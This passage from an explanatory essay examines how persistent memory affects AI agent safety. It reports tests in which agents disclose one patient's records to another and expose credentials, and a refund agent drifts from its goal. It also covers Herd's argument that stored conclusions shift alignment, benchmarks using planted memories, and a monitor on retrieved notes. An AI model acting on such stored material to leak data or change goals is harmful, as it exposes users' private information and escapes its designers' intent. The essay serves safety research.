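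In simulated medical and university offices, the rate rose with the size of the store and reached 30 to 50 per cent for designs that search widely through old notes. A design that mostly kept recent material stayed at around 10 to 20 per cent. In a typical failure, the agent answers one diabetic patient with details from another's records. The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so these are not rates to expect in practice. The measure counts the harm that memory adds but not any mistakes it prevents.

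The same team tested agents that run on a user's computer, keeping the risky note the same and adding only harmless material around it. As this material grew, the agents still exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the exposure rate reached 10 per cent of the 20 test tasks on OpenClaw and 30 per cent on another platform.

Most of the office failures are confusions between one case and another, and provide little evidence about goals. The refund agent came closer to a change of goal, because what it did to follow its instructions changed even though nobody had altered them.

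### Does memory change alignment?

Herd argues that this will happen in general. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers intend, and Herd claims that a system that learns in use can change its effective alignment while its stated goals stay the same. Suppose developers train an agent to be helpful and harmless to people. If the agent concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion, it will apply the old rule to new cases. In the symbols above, Q and π stay fixed, but the action changes because m does.

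Herd expects developers to add such memory anyway, because a system that cannot learn on the job is of limited use. Preventing harmful learning would be hard, since the same mechanism stores both instructions like "file reports in this folder" and beliefs like "some AI systems are people".

A stateless model can reach the same odd conclusion, but loses it when the session ends. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a particular bad conclusion in any session. Without memory, it acts on that conclusion in about one session in 100. If the agent stores the conclusion, never deletes it and always retrieves it, the chance that the agent is acting on it after 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such stored material as "silently authoritative", because later sessions treat a passing remark as established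 knowledge.

The same arithmetic applies to good conclusions. A user's correction also persists, and an agent that remembers being told not to share a patient's records may behave better than one that has to work it out every time. So memory makes changes last, whether they are good or bad. Herd accepts that reflection might helpfully make an agent's values more coherent, but says the outcome is hard to predict.

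People disagree about how much the frozen model limits the change. One commenter thought that most current alignment work would fail once systems had memory. Herd replied that such agents would still have a language model at their centre, so training that model well remains useful. The results above partly support both views. The reference-only instruction restored some, but not most, of the coding agent's lost refusals, so the model can discount its own notes to some extent.

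Such shifts can happen without long-term memory. Herd mentions reports of language models that made radical statements of values after talking to one another at length within a single session. A persistent store lets the next session start from the conclusions of the previous one.

When Herd wrote in April 2025, there was little evidence beyond anecdotes. Researchers have since built tests. *SEABench* (2026) compares an agent before and after it makes a series of updates to itself, with no attacker involved. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds planted memories, unreliable tools and biased feedback. Safety fell substantially in its tests, and fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent this. Both benchmarks measure whether behaviour becomes unsafe, but they do not yet show an agent reflecting on its values and settling on different ones, which is the part of Herd's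 argument that would matter most.

### Proposals to withhold memory

If lasting memory carries these risks, developers could leave it out. Two well-known proposals come close to this, but neither is simply a ban on memory.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. It could consist of many services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. Drexler separates the systems that do the work from the process that improves them. Developers can pool the experience of many deployed systems to train the next version, so a translation service can improve without carrying its own plans from one document to the next. Within a task, a service can keep whatever state it needs to finish.

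Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead of acting. One part generates theories about the world from data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to have no lasting goals that could drive actions or long-term plans, though it would still know a great deal and improve its theories with more data. Such a system could answer each question without a record of earlier ones, but for safety the proposal relies mainly on how the system learns and what it learns to do. Forgetting earlier questions would not make it safe if training had given it a goal that it pursued in every answer.

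Even if a model is built without memory, someone can also add memory to a product that uses it. A company that sells access to a stateless model cannot easily stop its customers from adding a file of notes, like the one in the ticket buyer's program. Herd's point about useful workers explains why customers would want to add one.

A less drastic option is to allow a store but control it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends separate rules for what an agent may write, keep, retrieve and delete. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that inspects the retrieved notes before the model answers. It caught 97 per cent of the violations in the medical office and 98 per cent in the university one, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. When the monitor raises a warning, the program can remove the suspect notes or have the model answer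 that request without any memory.
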